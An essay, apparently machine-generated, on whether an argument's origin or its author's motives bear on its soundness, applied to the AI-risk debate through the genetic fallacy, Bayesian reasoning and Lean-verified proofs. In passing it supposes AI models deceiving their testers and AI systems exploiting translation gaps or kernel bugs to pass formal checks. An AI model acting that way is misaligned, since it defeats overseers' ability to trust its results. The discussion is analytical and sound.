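# Does It Matter Why an Argument About AI Risk Was Made?

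## How an idea is found and how it is justified

An argument's origin includes who made it, when, why and how they found it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an argument's origin is relevant to its merits. The same disagreement arises in the public dispute over advanced artificial intelligence. Some people argue that AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe to warrant serious concern, while others argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that building AI faster is safe or beneficial. Each side accuses the other of choosing its conclusion first and finding reasons afterwards.

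One exchange shows what is at stake. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone on Earth. They objected that the book contains almost no empirical evidence, that its analogy between biological evolution and the training of AI breaks down, and that engineers can make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by correcting faults in one version after another. The three also run Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is that machines should eventually be able to do every job of economic value. In January 2026 Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In the comments there on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reader named Nick Laing called the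 arguments reasonable and then balked at the company: "I find it hard to read what they write in good faith". Laing would have been more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers with no such business. (Others answered that Yudkowsky and Soares draw salaries from their side of the question too.)

The essay would be word for word the same if a disinterested philosopher had signed it. How, if at all, should learning about the company change a reader's judgment of it?

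### Reichenbach's two contexts

The usual starting point is a distinction that Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, drew in the opening pages of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), a book about probability and induction. He wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from sociology and psychology. A sociologist might report that astronomers build observatories to watch the stars and that they are often musical, but only the first fact concerns the content of astronomy.

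Reichenbach needed a finer distinction to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology, because thinking is part of how anyone arrives at knowledge. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, in scientists as in everyone else. He therefore proposed that philosophers study a "rational reconstruction", a term he took from Rudolf Carnap. This is a logical substitute that starts and ends where the real thinking did but gets there by steps one could defend. He compared the difference to that between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it in public. He named the two sides the context of discovery and the context of justification, and assigned only the second to the theory of knowledge, in a passage that Richardson reprints in full in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*.

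The phrases were new names for an older idea. Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, treats the distinction as a modern version of an older contrast between the genesis of knowledge and its validity. Karl Popper had made a similar point in 1934. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he grants that how someone comes up with a new idea, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, may interest psychologists, but denies that it matters to the logical analysis of knowledge.

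### Kekulé's snake

The standard illustration is August Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene, a compound of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé said that he had been trying to work on a textbook, then turned his chair to the fire and half fell asleep. He saw atoms twisting like snakes, and one of the snakes seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if the carbon atoms formed a closed chain. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé told it.

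The evidence that benzene is a ring came from counting isomers, not from a dream about snakes. Isomers are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Every position on a symmetrical ring of six carbons is equivalent, so the ring hypothesis predicts that replacing one hydrogen with something else can yield only one compound. It predicts that replacing two can yield three, because the altered positions may be neighbours, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other.

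Rocke recounts that in 1861 and 1862 chemists thought they could distinguish two isomers of benzene and two of toluene, which is benzene with a single replacement. Those findings would have ruled out a ring. Over the next two years several chemists showed that the findings were mistaken, and the counts began to come out at one isomer for benzene, one for a single replacement and three for two replacements. By the time Kekulé published in January 1865, the case for the ring had gone from hopeless to rather good, although the dream had not changed.

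Rocke also points out that thinking up a structure was the easier part. A chemist who knew how many bonds each atom forms could draw more than 200 arrangements of benzene's twelve atoms. Others had sketched candidates before Kekulé, but he was the first to attempt a solid empirical argument for one of them. Some scholars doubt that the dream took place. Rocke is inclined to believe Kekulé, but nothing about benzene depends on who is right. Kekulé seems to have held a similar view. Hafner (1979), in *August Kekulé*, quotes him urging his audience to dream, but not to publish their dreams before a "vigilant intellect" had examined them.

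Kekulé's story shows that a strange origin can be harmless, but not that every origin is. His dream gave him no financial interest in the result and no reason to be selective about which isomers he reported, and any competent chemist could repeat the counts. People who write arguments about AI risk often do have something to gain, and their readers often can't check the evidence in the same way.

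### Which distinction?

Reichenbach's phrases now cover several distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common is between conceiving a theory and assessing how well the evidence supports it.

Aufrecht (2018) argues in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that Reichenbach meant a narrower distinction, between scientists' actual thinking and a tidied version of it fit for the public. The philosopher who tidies it removes detours and fills in unspoken steps, but must leave the scientist's logical errors in place. Judging whether the tidied argument is any good is a separate job, which Reichenbach calls the critical task and Aufrecht places outside both contexts. On this account, the context of justification contains the argument that a critic will later judge.

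Hoyningen-Huene, in *Context of Discovery Versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn*, looks instead for a core of the distinction that nobody in the debate has attacked, and finds it in the difference between describing and evaluating. Aufrecht quotes Sturm and Gigerenzer, who put this as two questions about any claim, how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified. She doubts that Reichenbach himself drew this distinction, but agrees that it can be useful.

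Hoyningen-Huene's version of the distinction suits disputes about motive best, so this report uses the two terms in his sense from here on. The context of discovery covers how an idea or argument in fact came about, including motives, luck and history. The context of justification covers the reasons that support it, judged apart from how anyone came to it. Bias rarely stops once a person has had an idea, and it also affects how that person tests it. Hoyningen-Huene's version counts facts about biased testing as part of discovery, while a division between conceiving and assessing would wrongly count them as part of justification. Leplin's *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification* also explicitly places descriptions of how people evaluate ideas in the context of discovery. Hoyningen-Huene's version also leaves open whether the way an argument came about is evidence of how well it is supported,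 because two questions can differ even when the answer to one is evidence about the other.

Reichenbach's tidying is still useful. Tidied, the argument about cars and planes runs roughly as follows. Engineers made earlier technologies safe by releasing versions, watching for faults and correcting them. AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but not in others. So engineers will have time to watch for faults in AI and correct them too. This version leaves out Mechanize and the remark that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to theology than to science, and it makes a gap in the argument easier to see. The faults that appear in the middle stage have to resemble the ones that would matter at the end, and a critic can question whether they do without knowing who wrote the essay.

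### The historians' objection

From the 1960s many historians and philosophers of science turned against the distinction, and Thomas Kuhn was the most influential of them. Kuhn's complaint, which George (2012) sets out, was that the distinction does not fit how scientists actually work. Much the same mixture of influences affects them when they choose between theories as when they think the theories up, and the choosing is not clearly more rational or objective. George replies that this is no problem for anyone asking how scientists ought to evaluate theories, since describing how they do evaluate them answers a different question. Siegel, in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology* (1980), defends the distinction against direct attacks and against philosophers who would make the theory of knowledge part of psychology. He concludes that it remains necessary for understanding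 how scientific claims purport to portray nature. George's reply succeeds, at least for the version of the distinction that contrasts two questions. But Kuhn's observation still has some force, because if loyalty and ambition affect how experts weigh evidence, the mere fact that a group of experts has accepted a theory is weaker evidence for it than it would otherwise be.

### Writing the last line first

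Yudkowsky (2007), whom Barnett and colleagues were attacking, gives a well-known model of the accusation that the two sides in the AI dispute make against each other. *The Bottom Line* imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Various signs hint at which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and perhaps they are never shiny. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, and only then lists reasons above it: B has a blue stamp, A is shiny, and B is lighter. The arguer leaves out any signs that favour A.

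Yudkowsky's point is that once the arguer has written that last line, no argument he adds above it, however clever, can make it a better guide to where the diamond is. The line shows which owner paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities and then writes that box B has an 85 per cent chance of holding the diamond. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number.

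An argument like the hired arguer's is a conclusion-first argument, meaning that its maker had settled the conclusion before looking for reasons. Plenty of honest inquiry also starts with a conclusion in view, but one that evidence could still change. Kekulé had his ring before he had much evidence for it, but he kept a draft among his papers for nearly a year, and in April 1865 he wrote to his former student Adolf Baeyer that his laboratory was gathering facts "to prove or disprove" the theory. If one believes the letter, contrary evidence could have changed his conclusion, whereas it would not have changed the hired arguer's. A contributor to *Against the Bottom Line*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, makes the related point that everybody gets a conclusion from some procedure, whether physics or a Ouija board, and that we should ask how good the procedure is.

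Most people fall somewhere between the two figures in the story, because a person can be more or less settled on a conclusion. Someone may be willing in principle to drop a conclusion but still demand three times as much evidence to drop it as to keep it.

Yudkowsky meant the story as a caution about one's own thinking. He warned against using it to dismiss unwelcome conclusions, since "my opponent is a clever arguer" is a convenient excuse for someone determined not to change their mind.

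### What the accusation is aimed at

Suppose critics are right that someone chose a conclusion first and then built an argument for it. The critics may be objecting to any of four things, and they don't always say which.

They may mean that the conclusion is false. In the auction, that would mean the diamond is not in box B. But the diamond was already in one of the boxes before anyone hired an arguer, so the hiring had no effect on where it is.

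Or they may mean that the argument is unsound. Strictly, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Most arguments about AI aim only to make a conclusion probable, so the fair standard for them is whether the premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the arguer says. A buyer can check whether box B has a blue stamp, and how often boxes with blue stamps contain diamonds, without asking about the arguer's fee. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating an origin as if it settled whether a conclusion is true or an argument is sound.

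A third possibility is that the arguer isn't justified in believing the conclusion, even if it is true and good reasons for it exist. If Kekulé had become certain of the ring in 1862 because of the dream alone, he would have been right by luck. Origin matters here because the complaint is only about how one person came to hold a belief. A chemist who read the isomer counts in 1866 could justifiably believe in the ring, whether or not Kekulé had been justified in 1862.

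Finally, the critic may mean that the arguer's word deserves little trust. This is mostly Laing's complaint. Laing grants that the arguments are reasonable but asks how anyone could trust the people making them. How much that should count depends on how far a claim rests on trust. Barnett and colleagues write that one chapter of the book spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens, which a sceptic can check in the book. Their reliability matters much more when they write that harmful behaviour in chatbots is rare, because most readers can check that only against their own limited experience.

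### Measuring what a statement is worth

"Worth little" can be made exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

To update on evidence, one multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of two probabilities: that of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and that of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds bear a blue stamp and 20 per cent of empty boxes do. The ratio for a stamp is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3. A buyer who starts at even odds that box B holds diamonds, then sees a stamp on it, moves to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

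The same calculation works for what people say. Suppose a curious inquirer names the right box 85 times in 100. The chance that this person names B is 0.85 if the diamond is in B and 0.15 if it is in A, a ratio of about 5.7. A buyer who began at even odds and knows nothing else should be 85 per cent confident in B after hearing the inquirer name B. The hired arguer speaks for B whenever B's owner pays more. If the bidding is unrelated to where the diamond is, the arguer is equally likely to speak for B whichever box holds it, so the ratio is 1.

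A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a buyer who thinks less of box B merely because a paid arguer praised it has made a mistake, just as a buyer who took the praise at face value would have. To lower the odds, the buyer needs some reason to think that praise for B is more likely when B is empty. Yudkowsky mentions one possible reason, which is that owners who fear their box is the worse one might bid higher for the arguer. If the owner of the empty box wins the bidding 60 times in 100, the ratio for the arguer's statement is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, and the buyer's confidence in B should fall from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. If instead owners with a better case to make bid higher and win 60 times in 100, the buyer's confidence should rise to 60 per cent.

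## Why a motive cannot make an argument unsound

An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true in any situation where all its premises were true. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. Take a short argument for optimism about AI:

1. Engineers can make a technology safe if its faults appear while there is still time to correct them.
2. The faults of AI will appear while there is still time to correct them.
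3. Therefore, engineers can make AI safe.

The argument is valid because there is no possible situation in which the first two lines are true and the third is false. Whether it is sound depends mostly on line 2, which is about AI systems and their faults. The definitions of validity and soundness don't refer to the person making the argument. When the faults will appear doesn't depend on whether the person who wrote line 2 owns shares in an AI company, or whether someone who denies line 2 is paid by a charity that campaigns against AI.

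The same goes for a single belief. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of the belief that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is on the mat, the belief is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking or from a blow to the head.

Some arguments aim only to show that their conclusion is probable. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, calls such an argument strong if its conclusion is unlikely to be false when its premises are true. This definition also does not mention the person making the argument.

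### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true, or an argument sound, by its origin. Klement dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s. In a 1926 review, the philosopher Mortimer Adler complained of a "fallacy of genetic interpretation", but most writers credit the modern name to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Srinivasan points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Cohen and Nagel described two mistakes under that name. One was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as early modern writers did when they worked out how language or government "must" have begun. The other was to substitute the history of a science or an institution for an analysis of its logical structure. Today's usage is closer to the second.

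Srinivasan also recounts the history of Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification. Reichenbach lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote *Experience and Prediction* in Istanbul. He appears to have drawn the distinction partly to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, nothing of philosophical interest follows from this story. The story may well make a reader want to agree with him, but by his own standard, his motive for drawing the distinction is not a reason to accept it.

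Klement found that logic textbooks disagree about whether praising an origin is the same error as condemning one. Some count any judgement, favourable or not, that is based on a belief's history, while others count only attempts to discredit the belief. Morris Engel's *With Good Reason* defines the fallacy as trying to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source. But Engel explains the error by saying that "how an idea originated is irrelevant to its viability", which would also rule out praise.

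The wider definition suits the AI dispute better, because people make the mistake in both directions. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose her seat otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer that her position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, one might admire her courage, but it would be equally fallacious to infer that she was right. Similarly, a researcher who gives up shares in an AI company to warn the public has shown that the warning is sincere, but not that the company's systems are dangerous.

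The handbook entry *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the error as arguing for a conclusion based solely on its origin. The word "solely" matters because origins are sometimes relevant.

### When an origin bears on the truth

Klement sets out several arguments from origin that are not fallacious. Each starts from the fact that somebody believes something.

Sometimes a belief is caused partly by the fact that makes it true. Suppose an engineer believes that an AI agent has deleted her company's customer database, and believes it because the deletion took down the page she was reading. It follows that her belief is true. Klement admits that this argument is nearly circular, since nobody could show that the deletion caused her belief without first showing that the deletion happened.

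It is usually more helpful to know that a belief came from a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. If a tester believes that a model will give instructions for picking a lock because of a test that is right 95 times in 100, someone who has not seen the results can infer that she is probably right. Klement also allows for causes that are merely good signs that the belief is true. An employee may believe that her company will release a new model next week because her manager has asked her to book the launch party, and that request makes the release likely.

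Both kinds of argument have negative counterparts. A belief can result from the fact that makes it false. Klement's example is a set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat look as if it is on top. In an AI version, a model deceives its testers into believing that it cannot deceive them. Klement hoped in 2002 that such cases were rare, but they will become more common if AI systems become good at fooling their testers.

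A belief can also come from a process that is "anti-reliable", Klement's word for one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. A commentator who believed the opposite of whatever the best-informed AI researchers said would be using such a process, if those researchers are usually right. In the extreme cases, which Srinivasan mentions, someone gets a belief from an all-knowing god who always tells the truth or always lies, so the belief's origin would settle whether it is true.

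### Unreliable is not the same as wrong

Klement's positive arguments are much easier to make than his negative ones. A belief gains support if it came from a process that is usually right, but showing that it is false requires a process that is usually wrong, and few processes are. Klement's example of an unreliable process is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time. He puts wishful thinking in the same class, as unreliable but not usually wrong. So if someone believes that AI is safe only because they want it to be, their belief is not evidence that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

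A numerical example shows why people mistake a motive for a flaw in an argument. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI safety has a 50 per cent chance of being true, then hears that a respected engineer believes it. The reader expects the engineer to judge such claims correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether they are true or false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so the reader's confidence rises to 80 per cent. Then the reader learns that the engineer was thinking wishfully and would have believed the claim whether or not it was true. The ratio becomes 1, and the reader's confidence returns to 50 per cent.

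That 30-point drop is only the loss of evidence for the claim, though it can easily feel like evidence against it. As with the hired arguer's praise for box B, the probability should fall below 50 per cent only if we have some reason to think the engineer's belief was more likely if the claim was false than if it was true.

Klement's asymmetry needs refining, because a random process is right half the time only on questions with two answers. If someone guesses the year in which AI will first do a certain job, and 20 years are equally likely, the guess has a 5 per cent chance of being right. Klement notices a similar case, an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions, and counts trusting the astrologer as anti-reliable. But the guess at the year is probably wrong because any one year was improbable to begin with, and learning that it was a guess leaves its chance at 5 per cent. Forecasts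 about AI, both gloomy and cheerful, are often detailed, so a critic who exposes one as guesswork may be right to call it probably false, but the reason is its detail rather than the forecaster's motive.

### Arguments with a premise about origins

People seldom know for certain what caused a belief, even their own, so they look for the best explanation. Klement describes being sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens without remembering how he knew. He rarely forms such beliefs at random, so the best explanation was that he had read it somewhere reliable, which meant it was probably true. He calls this way of reasoning from the existence of a belief to its truth "self-referential abduction" (abduction is inference to the best explanation).

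People on both sides of the AI dispute draw conclusions about AI systems from what experts think of them. Some argue that the systems are probably dangerous because many researchers who know them well believe they are, and the best explanation for that belief is that the researchers have seen signs of danger. Others argue that the systems are probably controllable because engineers who work with them every day are not afraid of them, and the best explanation is that the engineers know how controllable the systems are.

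A critic can reply to these arguments by pointing to the origins of the belief, saying that the worried researchers read the same few books and depend on the same few donors, or that the calm engineers own shares in their employers. Klement holds that such a reply is legitimate, though it looks just like the genetic fallacy. The original argument has the premise that a certain explanation of the belief is the best one. If another explanation is better, that premise is false and the argument is unsound.

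Here a fact about motive does show that an argument is unsound, but only because one of the premises is a claim about the causes of belief. "We have nothing to gain from this, so you can take our word for it" can be answered in the same way. The argument from cars and planes can't be, because none of its premises is about what anyone believes or why. Even when the reply succeeds, the conclusion is as likely as it was before anyone offered the argument.

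People can also rely on a premise about an argument's origins without making it part of the argument. Klement imagines finishing a long proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether he has proved it. He reassures himself that he rarely makes mistakes in proofs, so the best explanation for why he finds this one convincing is that it is correct. If somebody then reminds him that he was under stress or pressure to publish, he has less reason to be reassured, but the proof itself is no worse than before.

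### Russell's charge against Aquinas

Philosophers have long argued about whether it is wrong to start from the conclusion, and their main example is the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In his *History of Western Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell denied that Aquinas belonged with the best philosophers. He wrote that Aquinas knew the truth before he began, because the Catholic faith declared it, and that finding arguments for "a conclusion given in advance" was special pleading.

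*On the Lack of True Philosophic Spirit in Aquinas* (Oppy, 2001) quotes one of Russell's examples. Aquinas argued that marriage should last for life because a father is useful in educating children, being more rational than the mother and strong enough to punish them. Russell observed that a modern educator could reject both reasons, but that no follower of Aquinas would then stop believing in lifelong marriage, because the stated reasons were not the real ones.

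Anthony Kenny replied that philosophers often look for good reasons to hold beliefs they already have, and that accusing one of doing so need not be very damaging. The blog post *Russell's philosophic spirit* (2022) quotes a passage in which Kenny gives the example of Descartes, who sat by the fire in his dressing gown looking for good reasons to believe that he was doing so, and took a long time to find them. Russell himself spent hundreds of pages of *Principia Mathematica* proving that two and two make four, which he had believed all his life.

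Mark Nelson defended Aquinas at more length. *What the Problem with Aquinas Isn't* (Nelson 2006) restates his case that Russell's complaint depends on an unstated rule, which he calls Direct Argument Maximalism. Under this rule, a person may hold a belief only if no incompatible belief has better arguments on balance. The balance is the total value of the arguments for a belief minus the total value of those against it. An argument's value depends on how well justified its premises are and how well they support its conclusion. Nelson thought the rule arbitrary and likened it to crude utilitarianism, with arguments in place of pleasure.

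Graham Oppy agreed that the rule was hopeless, because under it "P, therefore P" would get the highest rating whenever P was already certain. But he denied that Russell had held it, since Russell accepted perception and memory as sources of belief. In his 2001 paper, Oppy took Russell's complaint to be that Aquinas was insincere, because he believed on the basis of revelation and then offered other reasons in public.

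Nelson had two good answers to this. One was that people often have several reasons for a belief and no single real one. He believes Pythagoras' theorem because of a textbook, some teachers, a diagram and a proof he worked through. The other was that anyone who wants to persuade people has to start from premises they accept. Aquinas wrote the *Summa Contra Gentiles* for readers who did not accept Christian scripture, as Russell himself had noted. Similarly, someone who fears AI mainly for the sake of future generations might talk to a senator about national security. That is honest as long as the speaker thinks the security argument is good.

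In *What the Problem with Russell Isn't*, Oppy (2009) conceded that his earlier reading of Russell had failed and offered another. On the new reading, Russell thought that the best philosophers investigate questions whose answers they don't think they already know, and that Aquinas mostly did not. Oppy still thought it plausible that Russell also saw a higher risk that someone in Aquinas's position would embrace bad arguments.

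Oppy and Nelson also disagreed about the purpose of *Principia*. Oppy held that the book was meant to show that mathematics can be derived from logic, not to convince anyone that two and two make four. Nelson answered that Russell had wanted since his youth to put mathematical knowledge on a secure footing. He also quoted the preface, where Whitehead and Russell say that their early deductions give reasons for believing the premises, because true consequences follow from them. On this account, familiar arithmetic is evidence for the unfamiliar axioms.

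Oppy makes the stronger case about the book's purpose, but his description of it helps Kenny. Oppy writes that Russell believed mathematics could be reduced to logic and set out to show it. So Russell did have a conclusion in advance, though not the one Kenny named. Readers didn't have to worry about that, because they could check the derivations line by line.

Russell's complaint doesn't show, on any of these readings, that any of Aquinas's arguments is unsound. To show that the argument about marriage was weak, Russell attacked its premises about fathers. Aquinas also didn't accept every argument for a conclusion he had fixed in advance. Nelson points out that Aquinas denied that anyone could prove the world had a beginning, although a proof would have suited him.

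Two parts of the complaint survive. One is about Aquinas as an inquirer and how much credit he deserves for discovery. The other is Oppy's point about risk, that a person who will keep the conclusion whatever happens has less to lose from a bad argument and may be less careful about using one. That is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

### A proof that a machine has checked

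In mathematics, people can check an argument almost completely. Maarten Boudry's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, uses the example of the belief that there is no largest prime number. Someone may have acquired it while drunk, from a Nazi maths teacher, or after betting money on it, but none of that matters to a person who has the proof at hand. A commenter rightly corrects Boudry for writing as if the proof made the belief's origin irrelevant to its truth. The origin was always irrelevant to its truth, and a person who has the proof simply no longer needs the origin as a clue.

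One recent proof has a very suspicious origin. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of results by an unreleased AI model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture is roughly that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to solve, even to a poor approximation.

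The conclusion was chosen long before the proof existed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her and had never doubted that it was true. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in success. Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable and compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. The day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

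The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules. Its input is the formal statement and the formal proof, and doesn't include the author's name, fee or reasons. Anyone who writes a proof in Lean states the theorem before proving it, just as Yudkowsky's hired arguer wrote down the conclusion before arguing for it. This order is harmless in Lean because the kernel rejects a proof that does not reach the theorem.

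According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers in one day, around 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI's motives were presumably the same for all 722 papers, so nobody could have picked out those three by thinking about its motives.

Motives can still matter where the check has gaps. Lean checks only the formal text, so someone has to make sure that text means what it should. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get it accepted. If the statement of the theorem is translated faithfully, an accepted proof establishes the theorem, but it may not be the proof in the English paper. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work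 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean, which he created, now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a computer-checked proof of consistency.

Anyone who wants only to pass the check has a reason to look for gaps like these, and so does an AI system whose training rewarded it for passing. A mathematician who knows this knows to test whether the formal statement matches the conjecture, whether the proof brings in extra axioms, and whether other kernels accept it. After those tests, knowing the motive doesn't help the mathematician judge the proof any further.

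In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true of a reader who hasn't studied the proof, but such a reader is trusting the checker and the people who tested it, and can do that without trusting OpenAI.

### Why arguments about AI get less protection

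Lean would accept the three-line argument for optimism if its first two lines were entered as axioms. It would also accept this argument: nobody can make a technology safe if its first serious fault disables the people who would correct it; AI is such a technology; therefore, nobody can make AI safe. The two conclusions contradict each other, but Lean checks only whether each one follows from its axioms. Everything people disagree about is in the axioms, which are claims about the world that need evidence.

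An argument is also invalid if a word changes its meaning between one premise and the next. An optimist may have good evidence that the faults of AI appear early, if "faults" means rude or mistaken answers from a chatbot, but the argument works only if the word also covers attempts to escape human control. A pessimist may have good evidence that AI systems pursue "goals" in the sense that they keep working at a task, and then need the word to mean something that a system would resist shutdown to protect. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities even in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general, and essays about AI are much looser than mathematical papers.

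Most arguments about AI are also inductive, and new information can weaken an inductive argument without making any premise false. Klement's example is a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. He will probably buy something. Add that he is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, and the inference collapses, though he is still a man in a suit walking into a store. In symbols, for a valid argument,

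P(conclusion, given the premises) = P(conclusion, given the premises and the origin) = 1

so long as the premises and the facts about origin can all be true together. For an inductive argument, the first two quantities can differ. A list of ten technologies that engineers made safe gives some support to the idea that they will make AI safe. It gives less if the writer left out the technologies that went badly, even though every item on the list is accurate.

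The numbers in arguments about AI risk are usually matters of judgment, and small biases in them compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and a fair judge would give each a probability of 0.7 if the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. An arguer who wants people to worry might put each figure at 0.85 and get about 44 per cent, while one who wants people to relax might put each at 0.55 and get about 5 per cent. None of the individual figures looks outrageous, and the multiplication is correct in each case. A reader who could establish the five probabilities independently could ignore the arguer's motives, as a mathematician can with a tested Lean proof. Most readers can't do that, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who chose the numbers.

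## What an argument's origin tells a reader who cannot fully check it

Readers who can't fully check an essay may find no mistakes and still have missed some. The essay's origin can help them estimate how likely that is.

### Screening off

One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the question. Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that figure:

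P(slippery, given sprinkler and night) = P(slippery, given sprinkler)

In this example, night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, so someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on can't use the time of day to better judge whether the pavement is slippery.

Yudkowsky applies this to expert opinion. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a reader who already has the arguments and can follow them learns little from it. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. The geologist deserves far more belief if neither gives an argument, but only slightly more if both give equally good technical arguments and the references check out. Some advantage remains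 because an expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and because judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience.

The same reasoning applies to motives. A reader who had verified every premise and step of an argument could ignore its author's shares in an AI company. But usually a reader knows only that they looked for a mistake and didn't find one. The motive is then still relevant to whether the argument is sound, because a motivated author may be more likely to produce an argument with a mistake that is hard to find.

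The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely give complete technical cases, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people rely too much on authority even where they can partly judge the arguments. Seventeen years later, another commenter answered that much of the public now has the opposite fault. The commenter argued that popular cranks do well in debates because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments, and that a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins a case. Yudkowsky's advice suits readers who seldom accept bad arguments, unlike the readers this commenter described.

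### The genetic heuristic

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, asks what determines how reliable a belief is, if its causes don't. For example, we can't search chess positions as a computer does, so we trust its move because we know how the program searches. He answers by distinguishing a belief's original cause from its present support, which is everything we now know for and against it. When the evidence is clear-cut enough, as it is for Kekulé's benzene ring, the idea's origin no longer matters.

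Yudkowsky thinks readers who lack such evidence should pay attention to sources. They should trust experts more if the field has earned respect, and distrust people with untrustworthy motives who "cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested calling this correct use of origins the "genetic heuristic".

Yudkowsky adds three rules of thumb. We should be suspicious of attacks on the origin of a belief we already dislike. When there are technical arguments, we should give them priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them. And when a source we relied on turns out to be untrustworthy, we should reconsider everything we got from it, without assuming that it is all false. Someone who took most of their opinions about AI from one writer or company, and later stopped trusting that source, should find it odd if they still hold every one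 of those opinions after reconsidering them.

People arguably use the heuristic too little. Some people are far more reliable than others, even among academics, but universities hide the difference by giving academics similar salaries and similar time to speak. People are also reluctant to say aloud that a speaker believes whatever suits them, because it is rude. Psychologists have catalogued many ways in which wishes distort belief, so readers know more about what to look for than they once did. And readers who ignore who made an argument are ignoring evidence.

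These are good reasons to think an argument's origin is informative, but weaker reasons to think people would use that information well, since a reader who knows of many biases can find one to fit any opponent. It helps to know roughly how much to discount an argument because of its origin, and to apply the same calculation to both sides.

### Calculating the discount

Suppose an advocate writes an argument for a claim, and a reader checks the argument. The probability that the reader finds no fault is *t* if the claim is true and *f* if it is false. A good reader has a high *t* and a low *f*, but *f* is seldom zero, because some bad arguments are hard to fault. If the advocate made only one attempt and the reader finds no fault in it, the likelihood ratio for the claim is *t* ÷ *f*.

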